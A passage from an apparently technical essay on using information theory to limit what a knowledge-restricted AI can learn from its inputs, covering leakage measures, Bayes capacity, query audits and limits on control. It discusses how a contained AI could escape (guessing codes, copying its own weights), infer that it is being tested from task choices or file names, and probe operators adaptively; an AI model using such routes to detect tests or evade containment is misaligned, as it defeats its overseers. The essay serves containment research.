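The two measures can give very different results. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows this with two short programs that each process a secret number. Suppose the number has 64 bits and the observer thinks all values are equally likely. One program publishes the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes only a 1. The other always publishes the last nine bits.

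| | Publishes everything if divisible by 8 | Always publishes nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the number afterwards | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 9 bits |

The first program is slightly safer by Shannon's measure, even though it reveals the entire secret one time in eight. It reveals almost nothing the other seven times, which keeps the average leak low.

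Fano's inequality uses the remaining Shannon entropy to limit how often a guess can be right, but the limit is often very weak. For a program that publishes 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, the inequality guarantees only that a guess will fail at least 81 percent of the time. The true failure rate is over 99.999999 percent.

Smith therefore proposed min-entropy leakage, which measures the chance of a correct guess directly, but acknowledged that no single measure can describe every threat. A third program that always publishes everything except the last three bits also leaks 61 bits by this measure. It is more dangerous than the first program if the observer can guess several times, because eight guesses are certain to include the right one. The first program may be more dangerous if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because the observer knows when it has the entire number and can avoid guessing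 the rest of the time.

### Goals other than guessing everything

An AI's goal may require only partial information about the world state, such as one depot's country or a location to within 500 km. In 2012, Alvim and colleagues introduced gain functions to describe such goals. A gain function *g*(*a*, *w*) gives the value of taking action *a* when the world is in state *w*. The action can be a guess, several guesses or a plan. For a plan, the gain can be the probability that it would work in that world.

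Before the query, the AI's best expected gain is

*S<sub>g</sub>*(*W*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w*) *g*(*a*, *w*),

and after it,

*S<sub>g</sub>*(*W* | *Q*) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w*) P(*q* | *w*) *g*(*a*, *w*).

The *g*-leakage of a query is the base-2 logarithm of the AI's best expected gain after seeing the answer divided by its best expected gain before. If the gain is 1 for naming the exact world state and 0 otherwise, *g*-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

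Measuring a leak only as a ratio can obscure how much it matters. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider 1,000 users who each have a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. For an observer who wants all the passwords, the chance of guessing them rises from 2<sup>−10,000</sup> to 2<sup>−9,990</sup>, which is still practically zero. For an observer who wants any one password, the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The *g*-leakage is 10 bits in both cases. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the chances before and after the leak, and suggest as a rough rule that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

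### A limit for every goal

An operator usually doesn't know what the AI believes or what it wants. The operator can still limit the leakage, by using a quantity that depends only on the channel. For each view, take the largest probability that any world state gives it, and add these up:

*C* = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*w*</sub> P(*q* | *w*).

This is the Bayes capacity. In the example of the urgent and routine requests, it is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. Its base-2 logarithm is the capacity in bits.

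The main theorem is that for every prior and every gain function with no negative values,

*S<sub>g</sub>*(*W* | *Q*) ≤ *C* × *S<sub>g</sub>*(*W*).

Alvim and colleagues call this the Miracle Theorem, and its proof is short. In the formula for the best expected gain after the query, we replace each P(*q* | *w*) with the largest value in its column of the channel. This can't make the total smaller because no gain is negative. The column's largest value is the same for every world state, so we can move it outside the inner sum. The part left inside is the AI's best expected gain before the query, and the values outside add up to *C*.

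No probability exceeds 1, so *C* is at most the number of possible views. If a query has at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible views, it can multiply the AI's chance of achieving any goal by at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>. This bound also holds for goals that concern facts merely correlated with those in the query. It does not cover a message that changes what the AI can do in some other way, such as by installing a new tool.

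The condition on negative gains is necessary. Suppose the AI gains 1 for guessing a fair coin flip correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong. Its expected gain is 0 before it learns the result and 1 afterwards, so the improvement can't be expressed as a finite factor, even though the AI received only one bit. A probability of success is never negative, so the theorem applies to any goal that the AI either achieves or doesn't.

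Without knowing the goal, no tighter limit is possible. Alvim and colleagues prove that for any prior that gives every world state some probability, there is a goal for which the leakage equals the capacity. Their example is a cancer test that detects 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 7 percent of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But if correctly identifying a cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly identifying a healthy person, the test multiplies the expected gain by 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, which is the Bayes capacity. So a query can help an AI achieve some goal even if it never changes the AI's best guess about the world.

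The name "Bayes capacity" appears in *Explaining ϵ in local differential privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2022). *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) reaches the same quantity by a different route. It defines maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which a view could raise an observer's chance of guessing any function of the secret, including a randomized one.

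### Working out the numbers

Suppose the operator may send only one of 1,024 tasks on a fixed menu. The query's capacity is then at most 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If the AI's chance of guessing some access code was 2<sup>−60</sup> (about one in a billion billion) before the query, it is at most 2<sup>−50</sup> (about one in a quadrillion) afterwards.

A menu also lets us understand the theorem without algebra. An AI that receives no query could pick one of the 1,024 tasks at random and act as if the operator had sent it. One time in 1,024, it would pick the task the operator would have sent, and would do as well as an AI that had received the query. Receiving the real query can therefore make success at most 1,024 times as likely. This argument assumes that the AI already has the menu, so the menu belongs in the record of what it knew beforehand.

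The same counting gives a limit for any fixed format:

| What the AI may receive | Number of possible views | Most that can leak |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or a no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One task from a menu | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 66 distances rounded to 100 km | 42<sup>66</sup> | About 356 bits |
| 66 distances in whole kilometres | 4,096<sup>66</sup> | 792 bits |
| Any text of 1,000 bytes | 256<sup>1,000</sup> | 8,000 bits |

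Each exact distance in the depot example is a whole number from 0 to 4,095, which takes 12 bits, so the 66 distances take 66 × 12 = 792 bits. Rounding to the nearest 100 km leaves 42 possible values, from 0 to 4,100, or about 5.4 bits per distance.

These limits cover only the contents of the request. If the operator can send it at any minute of the day, the 1,440 possible arrival times can carry another 10.5 bits, which is more than the menu itself carries. If the operator sends several queries, their limits add up.

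Numbering the depots at random reduces the leak a little, because the operator can't use the numbering to convey anything. There are 479,001,600 ways to number 12 depots, so this lowers the capacity of the exact table by about 29 bits, to 763.

Real distances also have to match the positions of points on a sphere. Twelve points on a globe have 24 coordinates, but 3 of these only describe how the whole pattern is rotated, so 21 numbers determine all the distances. At about 12 bits per number, a table of true distances carries roughly 250 bits. The higher limit of 792 bits holds even if a dishonest clerk fills the boxes with a coded customer list.

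Neither figure protects the depots' locations. A factor of 2<sup>250</sup> could raise even a one-in-a-trillion chance to certainty, so the theorem sets no useful limit on most goals. The menu gives a much stronger guarantee because the operator decided in advance to distinguish between only 1,024 situations.

### Rare queries

The theorem limits the AI's average success over all the views it might get, but a particular view can help it more than that limit. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two channels for a secret with three equally likely values. In one, every view raises the chance of the most likely value from 1/3 to 2/3. In the other, one view appears only a sixth of the time but identifies the secret, raising the chance from 1/3 to 1. Both channels have a capacity of exactly 1 bit, which corresponds to a factor of 2, but the rare view triples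 the observer's chance.

An observer who cared only about the luckiest outcome would therefore consider the second channel worse than its capacity suggests. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) generalises the theory to observers who combine their gains in ways other than ordinary averaging.

Saeidian and colleagues measure the leakage of a single view using the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any world state. In a deterministic channel, a view that the AI expected with probability *p* leaks log₂(1/*p*) bits. If the AI thought the operator had a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the flood-relief task from the menu, receiving that task leaks about 20 bits, twice the menu's capacity.

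Such surprises can't be common, because the average of this factor over all views equals the Bayes capacity (if the AI gives every world state a nonzero probability). So by the AI's own estimate, the chance that a view leaks at least *t* bits more than the capacity is at most 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. For a 10-bit menu, the chance that a query leaks 20 bits or more is at most 1 in 1,024.

Local differential privacy requires that no view be more than e<sup>*ε*</sup> times as likely in one world state as in another. Fernandes and colleagues prove that a single view can then multiply an observer's expected gain by at most e<sup>*ε*</sup>, whatever the observer's prior and goal. However, this standard rules out most useful queries. If the operator always sends the flood-relief task when there is a flood and never otherwise, the ratio of the task's probability with a flood to its probability without one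 is infinite. To meet the standard, the operator would have to send the wrong task some of the time.

The two standards can rank channels in opposite orders. Fernandes and colleagues compare two ways of adding noise to a survey answer of yes, maybe or no. The method with the smaller *ε* should be more private, but it multiplies an observer's average chance of guessing the true answer by 1.80, compared with 1.67 for the other method.

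### An audit for free text

The limit of 8,000 bits for a 1,000-byte text counts every possible string of bytes, including gibberish that no operator would send. An operator can get a lower figure by measuring how predictable the queries are. The method uses two inequalities:

*I*(*W*; *Q*) ≤ *H*(*Q*) ≤ the average of log₂(1/*M*(*Q*)).

*M*(*q*) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text *q*. The first inequality holds because a query can't carry more information about the world than it carries in total. The second holds because no method can compress texts below their entropy on average, and arithmetic coding can use the model's predictions to store a text in about log₂(1/*M*(*q*)) bits. The average on the right is the cross-entropy, which developers minimise when they train a language model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains the connection to compression.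 Any model gives a valid upper limit, but worse predictions make it looser.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that gzip, a common compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size. Language models reduce text that resembles their training data to about a tenth. At those rates, a 1,000-byte query counts as about 2,640 bits with gzip, or 800 with a language model.

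Other measurements vary widely. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, compressed a 152-kilobyte English book to 0.918 bits per byte with a small language model and additional predictors. At that rate, 1,000 bytes would take 918 bits. *Llamazip* (2025) needed 2.07 bits per character on average, or about 2,070 bits for a 1,000-character query in plain English. The operator therefore has to measure the actual queries instead of using a published rate.

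Published rates for long documents are also likely to be too low for short queries. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that models predict each character better the more text they have already seen, and in many kinds of text the improvement continues to about 10,000 characters. In a 1,000-byte query, the model has little earlier text to work from.

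The operator can lower the bit count by training the auditing model on similar queries. Rinberg and colleagues used this approach to halve the compressed size of text written by language models, adding small modules trained on particular subjects. The training queries have to be separate from those in the audit, because the model could otherwise memorise the audited queries and bring their bit count close to zero.

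### What the average leaves out

The audit limits Shannon leakage, so it has the weakness that Smith's programs illustrate. Suppose 99 of every 100 queries are the same standard message, and the hundredth is a long text that counts as 800 bits. The average is about 8 bits. If the theorem applied with *k* = 8, the AI's chance of achieving any goal could grow by a factor of at most 256. But if the long text contains a 60-bit access code, the AI's overall chance of learning the code rises from 2<sup>−60</sup> to 1 in 100.

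The operator can get a firmer guarantee by limiting each query instead of the average. At most 2<sup>800</sup> texts can have a probability of 2<sup>−800</sup> or more under the model, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. If a program blocks every query that needs more than 800 bits under the model, the AI can receive at most 2<sup>800</sup> different texts. A blocked query counts as one more view, which adds almost nothing to the capacity of 800 bits, so the theorem applies. An operator who wants a useful limit has to set it much lower, and may then have to shorten many queries or choose them from a menu.

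The average also has to cover every world the AI considers possible, weighted by the AI's beliefs, but the operator's records contain queries from only one world. This matters if the auditing model knows more than the AI. A modern model easily predicts "Paris is the capital of France", so it assigns the sentence only a few bits, but the sentence may be new information to a knowledge-restricted AI. The inequality still holds because its average includes worlds in which the operator would have named another city, and the model would assign those sentences many more bits. The records never contain those sentences, so the measured average is too low.

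The per-query limit has a similar problem, because the auditing model takes the place of the menu. That model's knowledge of the world helps determine which queries are allowed, so the guarantee assumes the AI already has that knowledge. It is safer to audit with a model that knows no more than the AI, ideally a copy of the AI. TypewriterLM, for example, averaged 1.60 bits per byte on events after its cutoff, and at that rate a 1,000-byte query about such events would count as 1,600 bits.

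### Which bits get through

None of these measures depends on what the bits are about. A yes-or-no answer about whether the AI is being tested has the same capacity as one about whether the firm has more than six aircraft.

A few well-chosen bits can sometimes be very useful. Rinberg and colleagues had a small language model, Claude Haiku, attempt problems in mathematics, science and programming. Haiku then asked a stronger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about Haiku's solution. On problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku then got 23 to 72 percent right on the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Most of this improvement did not come from Opus, however, because Haiku did nearly as well on most sets, and slightly better on two, when it answered its own questions. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the ten bits caused the improvement.

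Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a small leak can do great harm if the sender chooses it well. The argument starts from a problem described by the computer scientist Butler Lampson in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, which then sends a bill to its owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. An ordinary program has no reason to pick the most damaging part. But suppose the program and its owner can both reason, and share enough common knowledge to recognise which fact matters most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. They don't need the bill to agree on the question, so a single bit can convey the answer.

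The limit on information remains true in this case, but it no longer implies a limit on harm. Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the connection:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The last condition is very hard to meet when the harmful fact has a yes-or-no answer. If the AI thinks a test and real use are equally likely, the fact has an entropy of 1 bit, and even a menu of two tasks has enough capacity to reveal it. If the AI thinks the chance of a test is only one in a thousand, the entropy is about 0.011 bits, so the channel would have to carry almost no information to meet the condition.

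An honest operator meets the first condition, but a language model that chooses the AI's tasks may not if it knows whether the AI is in a test or in real use. If two tasks on the menu would serve the operator equally well, the model could choose the first in a test and the second in real use. A knowledge-restricted AI that recognised the pattern would then learn which situation it was in, even though the menu stayed within its 10-bit limit. An honest operator can reveal this by accident, for example by sending a file with "evaluation" in its name.

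## What a limit on bits does and does not limit

If an operator limits each query to ten bits, each query can multiply the AI's chance of reaching any goal by at most 1,024. The operator may also want to know whether an AI that receives few bits about the world can do little in it, and whether such an AI will know little about the world.

### What a bit is worth to a controller

Control theory studies how devices such as thermostats and autopilots steer a system towards a chosen state. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd measured a controller's success by how much it reduces the system's entropy. For example, a ball that may start anywhere in a room but always ends in the same corner has lost all its entropy. They compared a blind controller, which acts without observing the system, with one that observes it first.

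Let *X* be the system's state before the controller acts, *X′* its state afterwards, and *C* the action the controller chooses. Then

*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X′*) ≤ *B* + *I*(*X*; *C*),

where *B* is the most entropy that a blind controller could remove with the same set of actions. Each bit the controller gathers about the system therefore lets it remove at most one bit more than it could blind.

The proof treats a controller that has made an observation as a blind controller facing a narrower range of states. Whatever the controller observed, it can remove at most *B* bits of the remaining uncertainty, which averages *H*(*X* | *C*). The final entropy is therefore at least *H*(*X* | *C*) − *B*, and subtracting this from *H*(*X*) gives the limit.

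Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the result any more certain, so *B* is zero. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and can always make sure the switch ends up off, which removes exactly one bit of uncertainty.

A controller can also waste what it learns. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd consider a device that measures how far an object is from a target and moves it back by that distance. If the measurement error is typically as large as the distance itself, the measurement provides half a bit of information, but the object's position ends up as uncertain as before because the error replaces the original uncertainty. If the device instead moves the object by half the measured distance, it reduces the uncertainty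 by the full half bit.

Chaotic systems provide the best argument for limiting an AI's inputs, because small differences in them grow and a controller therefore needs a steady supply of information. If uncertainty doubles at every step and no available action can damp it, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep its uncertainty from growing. An AI that knew the state of such a system to one part in 1,024 and then received nothing more would lose track of it after ten steps.

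But some actions need no information. A handbrake stops a car whatever its speed, and an AI that can cut the power to a building can do so without information about who is inside. In such cases *B* is large, and the limit allows a lot of control with no bits.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of success. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as only a prerequisite for control. Someone who has to go out dressed for the weather could stay in bed instead, which would make the outcome perfectly predictable. That removes all the entropy without a weather forecast but leaves the task undone, so the inequality doesn't show how much information the task requires.

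### A condition for containing an AI

Supporters of input boxing have turned the same idea into a condition for containment. Let *I*<sub>AI</sub> be the number of bits the AI has about its surroundings, from its training and everything it has observed since. Let *I*<sub>escape</sub> be the number it would need for the least demanding way of escaping. The AI is boxed if

*I*<sub>AI</sub> < *I*<sub>escape</sub>.

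This condition is appealing because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is. We already assume that the AI draws every possible conclusion from the information it has, so being cleverer would not give it more bits.

The condition does not account for lucky guesses, however. Suppose the only way out is a door with a random 60-bit code, and the AI has learned 59 of the bits. The AI satisfies the condition, but it has a one in two chance of opening the door on its first attempt. If it has learned 50 bits, the chance is about one in a thousand. Each missing bit halves the chance, which never reaches zero. Repeated attempts raise it again, and a million different guesses make up for about 20 missing bits. An operator should therefore aim for a wide margin and limit the number of attempts.

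### The password and the million switches

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth conjectured that *N* extra bits of observation could never give a system more than *N* extra bits of optimisation, meaning control over which state the world ends up in. Wentworth then found a counterexample.

Suppose a machine accepts a 50-bit password followed by a million-bit message. If the password is right, the machine sets a million switches as the message specifies. Otherwise it does nothing. An AI that has to guess the password succeeds about once in a quadrillion attempts, so on average it sets about a billionth of a switch per attempt. An AI that has seen the password sets all million. Learning 50 bits therefore multiplies the number of switches the AI sets on average by 2<sup>50</sup>.

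The 2<sup>*k*</sup> theorem allows this. If the AI's gain is the number of switches it sets, then 50 bits can multiply the expected gain by at most 2<sup>50</sup>, and the password reaches that limit. The theorem limits how much the bits can raise the AI's chance of success, but not how much the AI can do once it succeeds.

The machine obeys Touchette and Lloyd's limit, even though 50 bits of information remove a million bits of entropy from the switches, because of how they define *B*. It is the most entropy that a blind controller could remove from the most favorable starting situation, even if that isn't the actual one. In one possible situation, the password is certain to be the one that the blind controller always enters. The controller can then set all the switches, so *B* is already a million bits.

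| | What it measures | Limit for this machine | What the AI achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>*k*</sup> theorem | Growth in expected gain | 2<sup>50</sup> times | 2<sup>50</sup> times |
| Touchette and Lloyd | Entropy removed | 1,000,050 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

Both limits hold, but only the first helps an operator decide whether to let the password through, because the second counts the machine's power as something the AI already had.

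Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is useful only because it leads to further information, which the box also keeps out. This is a good answer for many passwords. An AI that opens an email account but can't read the messages has gained little, and an AI that knows nothing about the million switches can't tell which settings would help it. The reply fails when the AI already has the message it wants to send. An AI that wanted to copy itself to another computer, for example, would send its own weights, and it would need to know very little about the world outside the box.

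Someone also has to build such a lock, and supply it with components in a known state, before a few bits can have such a large effect. It needs those components because the known laws of physics don't destroy information at the microscopic level. A machine therefore can't simply erase the old settings of its switches and has to move that information somewhere else.

The AI also has to know how the lock works. Suppose a world has about a billion bits, so specifying the location of any one of them takes 30 bits. A rule compares two bits and, if they match, swaps a million pairs of others. Writing the rule out swap by swap, with four locations each time, takes 120 million bits, far more than the million bits it gives control over. But if the pairs lie in order, the same rule can be written as a loop of about 140 bits. People can use a bank account without knowing the bank's software because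 of this kind of regularity.

How useful a leaked bit is depends a lot on what the AI already knows. A four-digit PIN carries about 13 bits, which are very useful to an AI that has the card number and understands banking, but almost useless to one that has never heard of money. Many systems in human society give great power to anyone who has a short code, so an operator should keep both the codes and the knowledge of what they unlock from the AI.

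### Who could estimate what an escape requires?

Applying the condition for input boxing requires a number for *I*<sub>escape</sub>. Researchers can calculate something similar for small artificial worlds. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a world with *n* states and *m* possible actions, in which every set of rules for moving between states is equally likely. They prove that seeing a complete plan that is optimal for some goal reveals exactly *n* log *m* bits about those rules. Each action is equally likely to be the best one in each state, so with four actions the plan reveals two bits per state, or 2,000 bits in a world with 1,000 states.

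That figure is for a plan that makes the best choice everywhere, but an escape may require only one path. If that path has ten steps, with four choices at each, 20 bits are enough to specify it, and an AI acting at random would find it about once in a million attempts. If the AI can escape by asking a careless operator to copy a file, it may need no information about the operator.

Outside such artificial worlds, nobody can list all the states or all the ways to escape. An engineer can count the bits in a door code, but *I*<sub>escape</sub> depends on the easiest way out, and engineers may not have thought of it. *I*<sub>escape</sub> also depends on what the AI already expects. Guessing that a router still has the password "admin" takes very few bits for an AI that has read about routers and many more for one that hasn't.

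The 2<sup>*k*</sup> theorem doesn't need this number, but it does need the AI's chance of escaping before it receives the query, which is almost as hard to find. Without knowing that chance, an operator can limit how much more likely a query makes escape, but can't tell whether escape is still unlikely. The condition is a useful way to think about containment, but no operator can currently check that a real system meets it.

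### Knowledge that costs no bits

Counting bits has a different weakness as a limit on knowledge. Shannon's theory contains a rule called the data processing inequality, which says that computing on data can't increase the information it contains about anything else. If *t* is any calculation, then

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Standard information theory does not count what an AI works out by thinking as new information. This suits a cautious designer, who wants a limit that holds however hard the AI thinks. But the rules and training method behind AlphaZero's superhuman play are short, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory therefore seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper rejects that conclusion because the trained network is large and plays extremely well.

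Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X* is the average surprise of the best method in the set:

*H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average of log₂(1/*f*[*X*](*Y*)) for any *f* in *V*,

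where *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that method *f* gives to the true value of *Y* after seeing *X*. The usable information is the difference that seeing *X* makes:

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*X* → *Y*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* includes every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If *V* is smaller, calculation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader who can't break the code gets practically none of it until someone decrypts the messages.

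The number 3,127 is the product of the primes 53 and 59, so anyone who sees it has, in Shannon's sense, also received its factors. Finding those factors takes a moment, but factoring a product of two very large primes can take an impractical amount of work. An operator who sends the AI a file encrypted with a public key the AI also has should therefore count the whole file as revealed, even if the AI can't read it yet.

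Shannon's measure can also make a message look harmless when it isn't. Suppose the AI already has a large number used to encrypt someone's messages, and the operator sends the AI the number's factors. The factors follow from the number, so the measured leakage is zero, but an AI that couldn't have computed them can now read the messages.

Counting the possible messages gives a valid limit even for an AI with little computing power, because that AI could have picked one at random. An operator who is unsure how well the AI can calculate should use this limit rather than rely on a low figure for mutual information.

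Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider only models that run within a fixed amount of computing, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The size of that model is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The size of the unpredicted part is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer.

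A file of randomly generated access keys has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn except the keys themselves. The reverse can happen with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The rules produce recognisable objects that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning how the objects behave. Its model may end up longer and richer than the program that generated the data.

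Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between a model's training curve and its final level. If a model's surprise fell steadily from 4 bits to 2 bits per token over its first million tokens and then stayed there, the estimate would be a million bits. They don't claim that epiplexity shows whether the learned structure is useful for a particular task, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the AI has learned something dangerous.

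A limit on bits restricts what the AI learns about facts that could have been otherwise, such as a client's name. It doesn't restrict what the AI can work out from rules it already has, such as better algorithms, stronger strategies or ways to break a code, though a developer might want to restrict these too. An AI trained only on mathematics could learn a great deal this way without receiving a single bit of information about the world.

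### Measuring the planet with a list of distances

The depot example shows how much an AI can learn from numbers that look uninformative. Suppose three of the depots form a triangle with sides of 2,000 km, and a fourth lies halfway along one side. On a flat surface, the fourth depot would be 1,732 km from the opposite corner. On Earth, it is 1,739 km away.

The difference reveals the planet's radius. The line from the corner to the midpoint divides the triangle into two right-angled halves, and on a sphere of radius *R* their sides satisfy

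cos(2,000/*R*) = cos(1,000/*R*) × cos(*h*/*R*),

where *h* is the distance from the corner to the midpoint. With *h* = 1,739 km, the solution is close to the true radius of 6,371 km. Because the operator rounds *h* to whole kilometres, this one figure narrows the radius only to between about 6,300 and 6,700 km, even if the other distances are exact.

The complete table allows much better estimates. The positions of 12 depots relative to each other take 21 numbers to describe, and the radius makes 22. The AI has 66 distances, which leaves 44 to check whether a sphere is the right shape. If it finds the radius accurately, it can calculate that the planet is about 40,000 km around. Because that number is so round, the AI might guess that whoever invented the kilometre had measured the planet first. The guess would be correct, since the metre was originally defined as one ten-millionth of the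 distance from the North Pole to the equator.

None of this breaks the release policy or the limit of 792 bits. The operator may never have thought of the planet's size as a fact to hide. Rounding to the nearest 100 km would hide the difference in this triangle, since 1,732 and 1,739 both become 1,700. In a triangle with sides of 4,000 km, the difference grows to about 60 km, so rounded tables of longer distances may still reveal the curvature.

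### Three frames of a falling apple

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about deduction in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay told partly as a story. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He means that it would be seriously considering both general relativity and Newton's simpler theory by then, not that it would prefer general relativity. The blogger titotal quotes and disputes this passage.

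A limit on bits wouldn't settle this dispute. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. Three frames have far more capacity than is needed to write down the equations of general relativity, so the answer depends on whether the frames contain evidence for those equations.

Three webcam frames of a falling apple contain very little information about physics. Three positions at equal intervals are just enough to calculate one constant acceleration. They can't show that the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration, nor can they show that gravity weakens with distance or that light has a finite speed. Relativity changes the apple's predicted path by less than one part in a billion, which is too small to see in an image 480 rows high. Newton's theory fits the frames equally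 well and is easier to write and calculate with.

Physicists can reach something like general relativity from quantum theory by assuming that a certain type of particle carries gravity. In Yudkowsky's defence, an AI that knew quantum theory might therefore think of relativity without evidence from the apple, but the idea would then come mostly from what the AI already knew and little from the webcam. The weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim remains plausible: an AI with enough computing power could list short mathematical theories before it saw anything, and relativity might be among them.

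A developer would find it difficult to hide general laws of nature from a very capable AI, because the laws are short and apply everywhere. Particular facts are much easier to hide. For example, an AI could not work out the name of an air-freight firm's client by thinking about an apple, however long it thought. Chaos is another obstacle for the AI, because tiny unknown differences grow until they dominate the outcome. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, but could not recover the information that chaos has made unpredictable.

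### Asking old models for new physics

Researchers can use historical language models to test how far an AI can get from limited knowledge. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues propose similar tests with inventions and discoveries made after 1930, including a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for photocopying.

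The first results are mostly failures. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on data from before 1900 to see whether it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets. But it mostly imitated the language of old physics without connecting the observations.

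The prompts gave the model a lot of help. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect and described the thought experiment of a person in a lift, which was an important step towards general relativity and provides much of the insight. Even choosing which observation to mention is a hint. If a physicist in 1900 knew of 1,000 puzzling results, pointing to the one that mattered would provide about 10 bits. This help makes the model's failures more informative, and it makes the one near success weak evidence that the model could have found the idea alone.

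A model that appears to rediscover something may have read about it in later text that leaked into its training data. 张 reports that Talkie-1930 sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Luo and colleagues note that even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a later account. Anyone testing whether a model can rediscover something has to search the training data for the discovery and for later descriptions of the problem it solved.

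Levine and colleagues also tested whether Talkie-1930 could write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades after the model's cutoff. They put a few example programs in the prompt, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). In one task, the model saw the encoder for a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and had to write the decoder. A decoder shifts the letters back, so the encoder already contained most of the answer. The result shows that the model can adapt an unfamiliar pattern, though not that it could have invented programming. Adapting patterns matters for a knowledge-restricted AI that receives examples with its tasks.

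Plenty of data doesn't guarantee that a model will find the underlying law either. 张 describes an experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that such failures have a structural cause. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations, and he couldn't deduce its starting assumptions because deduction itself needs assumptions. Zahavy concludes that the discovery required a third kind of reasoning, which proposes new explanations, and that language models lack it.

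That conclusion is too strong to use as a safety guarantee. 张 also reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced new abstractions. The historical models are also small, and their training data is limited to old texts that survive in digital form. Their failures show what weak reasoners miss, but the developer of a knowledge-restricted AI may want it to reason very well while knowing as little as these models do.

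## When the AI's answers shape the next query

An AI that reasons well can also use its own answers to find things out. Suppose it proposes a round trip for the air-freight firm, and the operator replies that the leg from depot 4 to depot 9 won't work. The AI now knows something that was not in the 66 distances. A runway may be closed, or there may be a border that the firm's aircraft can't cross. The AI can then propose another trip to test a different leg and learn a little more from the reply.

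An AI is an adaptive adversary if it uses earlier replies to choose outputs that will make later replies more informative. It needn't intend any harm, because an AI trained to get its answers accepted has the same reason to find out what the operator wants.

### Everything the operator does is a reply

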